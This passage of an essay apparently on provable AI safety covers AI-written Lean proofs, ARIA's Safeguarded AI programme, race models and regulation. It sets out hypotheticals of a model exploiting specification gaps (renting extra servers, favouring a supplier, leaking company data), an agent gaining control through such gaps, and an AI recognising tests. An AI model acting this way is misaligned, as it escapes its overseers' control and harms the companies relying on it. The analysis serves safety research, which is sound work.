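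Teams in this model choose more safety when precautions delay them less. Suppose new tools reduce the delay, so that a team's score is c − ks, with k below 1. The same reasoning then gives s = µ/(ken). The five teams in the second row of the table choose s = 0.2, but if k falls to 1/5, they choose complete safety, even though they are as hostile as before.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

Until recently, proofs about software took a great deal of work. According to a 2026 call for research proposals from Ammann's programme, the effort was about 27 person-years for the seL4 microkernel and six for the CompCert compiler. The seL4 developers had reported a lower figure of 20 person-years in 2009.

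AI has since made large proofs much faster to produce. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a new five-year grant of about £934,000 to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, as Asher recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* (2026). That project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions about what to prove next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a shared map of which statements depended on which.

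Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the mistakes they found in the published arguments were minor, but they had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

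This kind of checking is already useful for new mathematics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that three papers were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code.

Results for software have improved too. A 2025 benchmark tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they met given specifications. Ammann's call gives a 27% success rate for the Lean tasks. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* reported that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. Part of the improvement comes from a more generous set-up, which let GPT-5.4 search Lean's mathematical library and gave it up to 50 calls per task.

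Larger programs followed within months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Nobody will read proofs of that length, but a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called formal verification a fringe pursuit but forecast that AI would bring it into mainstream software engineering. Less than a year later, the forecast looks reasonable.

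Developers can also reuse formal work. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a 16-million-line library based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and anyone can import its definitions and theorems into a new proof. Companies could also share world models and specifications, and split the cost. Developers can use one formal model of a processor for every program that runs on that processor. If 500 companies split the cost of a £10 million model of an electrical grid equally, each would pay £20,000.

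A gatekeeper has another advantage that grows as learned systems improve. The operator of the server hall can replace the AI system with a better one every month without redoing any proofs, whereas a company that relies on tests has to repeat them for each new model.

### Why theorems are easier than conduct

Most of this progress concerns mathematics and code, where people can state clearly what they want to prove. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Lean's main library already contained that statement, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved that version. The theorem needs no model of the environment, and nothing anyone does later can make it false.

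Safe conduct is much harder to specify. When applied to the purchasing agent, the formulas for power and harm either forbade something the customer wanted or allowed something the customer didn't. No library contains an agreed definition of undue influence that a program could check a new definition against. A proof about influence must also make assumptions about how customers and suppliers will respond to the agent, and the agent's messages can change those responses.

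Mistakes also have worse consequences. When Claude's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, Anthropic lost some computing time. If a company finds a gap in its specification only after an agent has gained control through it, the company may no longer be able to correct the agent.

Ordinary software lies somewhere in between. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate part of the company's software into a formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not show the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification behind it. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, so they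 have an interest in this conclusion. But Ammann also expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and her programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

### A proved program and its author

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct whatever Claude was trying to achieve. Ammann's call states the general principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". For the same reason, a correct proof reveals very little about its author's aims.

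Suppose a language model writes the server program and proves that the program never holds more than ten servers. The proof doesn't cover the model, which runs elsewhere and, if it has internet access, could rent fifty machines for its own use while it works. The model could also exploit whatever the specification leaves open, by writing a program that stays within the limit but buys every server from a supplier the model favours, or sends copies of the company's data to somebody else.

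People can limit this danger by writing the specification themselves, but they will want AI to help with that too, which makes the AI's aims matter more. Ammann lists this among her programme's open questions. How much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she asks whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Tegmark proposes turning what a learned system discovers into verified code and running that code instead of the system. His talk *Provably Safe AI* gives the example of a program for adding binary numbers that researchers extracted from a trained network. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training, so it can now replace the network.

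Hatfield-Dodds objects that people will soon turn a capable tool into an agent. All they need is a short loop:

1. Describe the situation to the tool and ask which action would be best.
2. Carry out the answer, for example by sending it to a robot.
3. Observe the result and go back to step 1.

This argument is strong for any tool that can answer general questions about what to do. It doesn't apply to the binary adder, which only adds numbers however often a loop calls it. The programs that are easiest to verify therefore tend to be hard to turn into agents, but customers will also want tools that give general advice. A gatekeeper between the first two steps could block unsafe answers, if whoever writes the loop includes one.

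### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aimed to make gatekeepers a practical choice for developers. At its launch in April 2024, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, as The Next Web reported in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The first of the programme's three strands would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. For the second, ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop machine learning that could use those tools. The third would test gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and had nine research teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

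In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because it expected general-purpose models to make the work unnecessary. It put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He also suggested that AI companies have a commercial reason to adopt the tools, because they want difficult tasks to train their models on and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

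ARIA then dropped the next round of trials in physical systems. According to Ammann's programme page, the trials were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and the hypothesis proved false.

The programme's new thesis, from May 2026, focuses first on cybersecurity. A call for proposals that month offered £20 million, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams to build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for another team to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles (six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for review) so that they can choose harder targets as AI improves. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose aims range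 from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's programme still accepts applications.

Ammann's call argues that defenders can gain the advantage in cybersecurity because the behaviour of code that attackers reach over a network is bounded and can, in principle, be described completely. The argument excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, and the call estimates that the remaining attacks, on code alone, account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even if defenders stopped all of these remaining attacks, an AI system could still seek control through people.

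### Could the law change the competition?

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AGI without at least a quantitative limit on its risks. He compares this to drug law, which does not allow a company to sell a medicine without knowing how often it causes side effects.

Current laws require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that developers can use to comply lists loss of control as one of those risks. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. Neither law sets a maximum probability of harm or requires a proof.

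Under the race model, a stricter law could help even if some developers escape it. For the two teams that would each choose s = 0.5, a law requiring 0.9 would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10% if it applied to both. If it applied to only one, the other would do best by choosing about 0.75, because it could beat a slower rival without sacrificing as much safety. The chance of disaster would then be about 20%.

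The regulated team wins about 36% of these races, down from 50%. But its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% to 0.36 × 0.9, or about 33%. A company that cares more about winning than about avoiding a disaster would still oppose the law. The calculation assumes that the unregulated team knows its rival has to be careful.

A real law would need a way to measure s. AI developers could count failures in tests, as drug companies count side effects in trials. It takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and about three million to support a limit of one in a million. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested. A proof could give a much lower limit with fewer runs, but a regulator would have to approve its world model and specification.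 Otherwise a company could comply by proving something easy, such as a limit on its own agent's servers.

One advantage of proofs is that regulators and rival countries could check them without trusting the developer. Ammann points to research on certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. In the race model, teams take more risks when they learn about each other's abilities, so a certificate that revealed only a system's safety would be better than letting outsiders inspect the whole project. Each side would still need evidence that the other was running the system it had certified.
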